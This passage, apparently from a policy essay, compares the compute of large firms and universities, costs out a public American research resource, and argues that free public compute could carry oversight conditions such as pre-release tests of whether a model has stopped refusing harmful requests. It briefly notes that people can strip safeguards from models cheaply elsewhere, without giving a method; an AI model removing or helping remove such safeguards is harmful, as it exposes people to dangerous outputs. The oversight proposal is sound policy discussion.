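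Outsiders who have the weights still need chips. NTIA reported in 2024 that Meta expected to own 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, while leading American universities had only hundreds. Planners of the shared American research resource requested about $430 million a year, which was also meant to pay for data, software and training. Half of that, spent on chips, would cover nearly 80 training runs a year at the $2.75 million that Olmo 3 Think cost, or several hundred post-training runs for a model of that size. It would not cover one new frontier model, which Konwinski estimates would cost billions of dollars.

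Public compute therefore suits alignment work better than it suits competing with the largest companies. It is also one of the few options that can add oversight without making research harder, because free compute gives researchers a reason to accept conditions. A public centre could ask each group to test whether its model has stopped refusing harmful requests before publishing it, and could provide the tests and the staff to run them, which small groups often lack. People who want to remove safeguards would rarely apply, since they can do it elsewhere for a few dollars.
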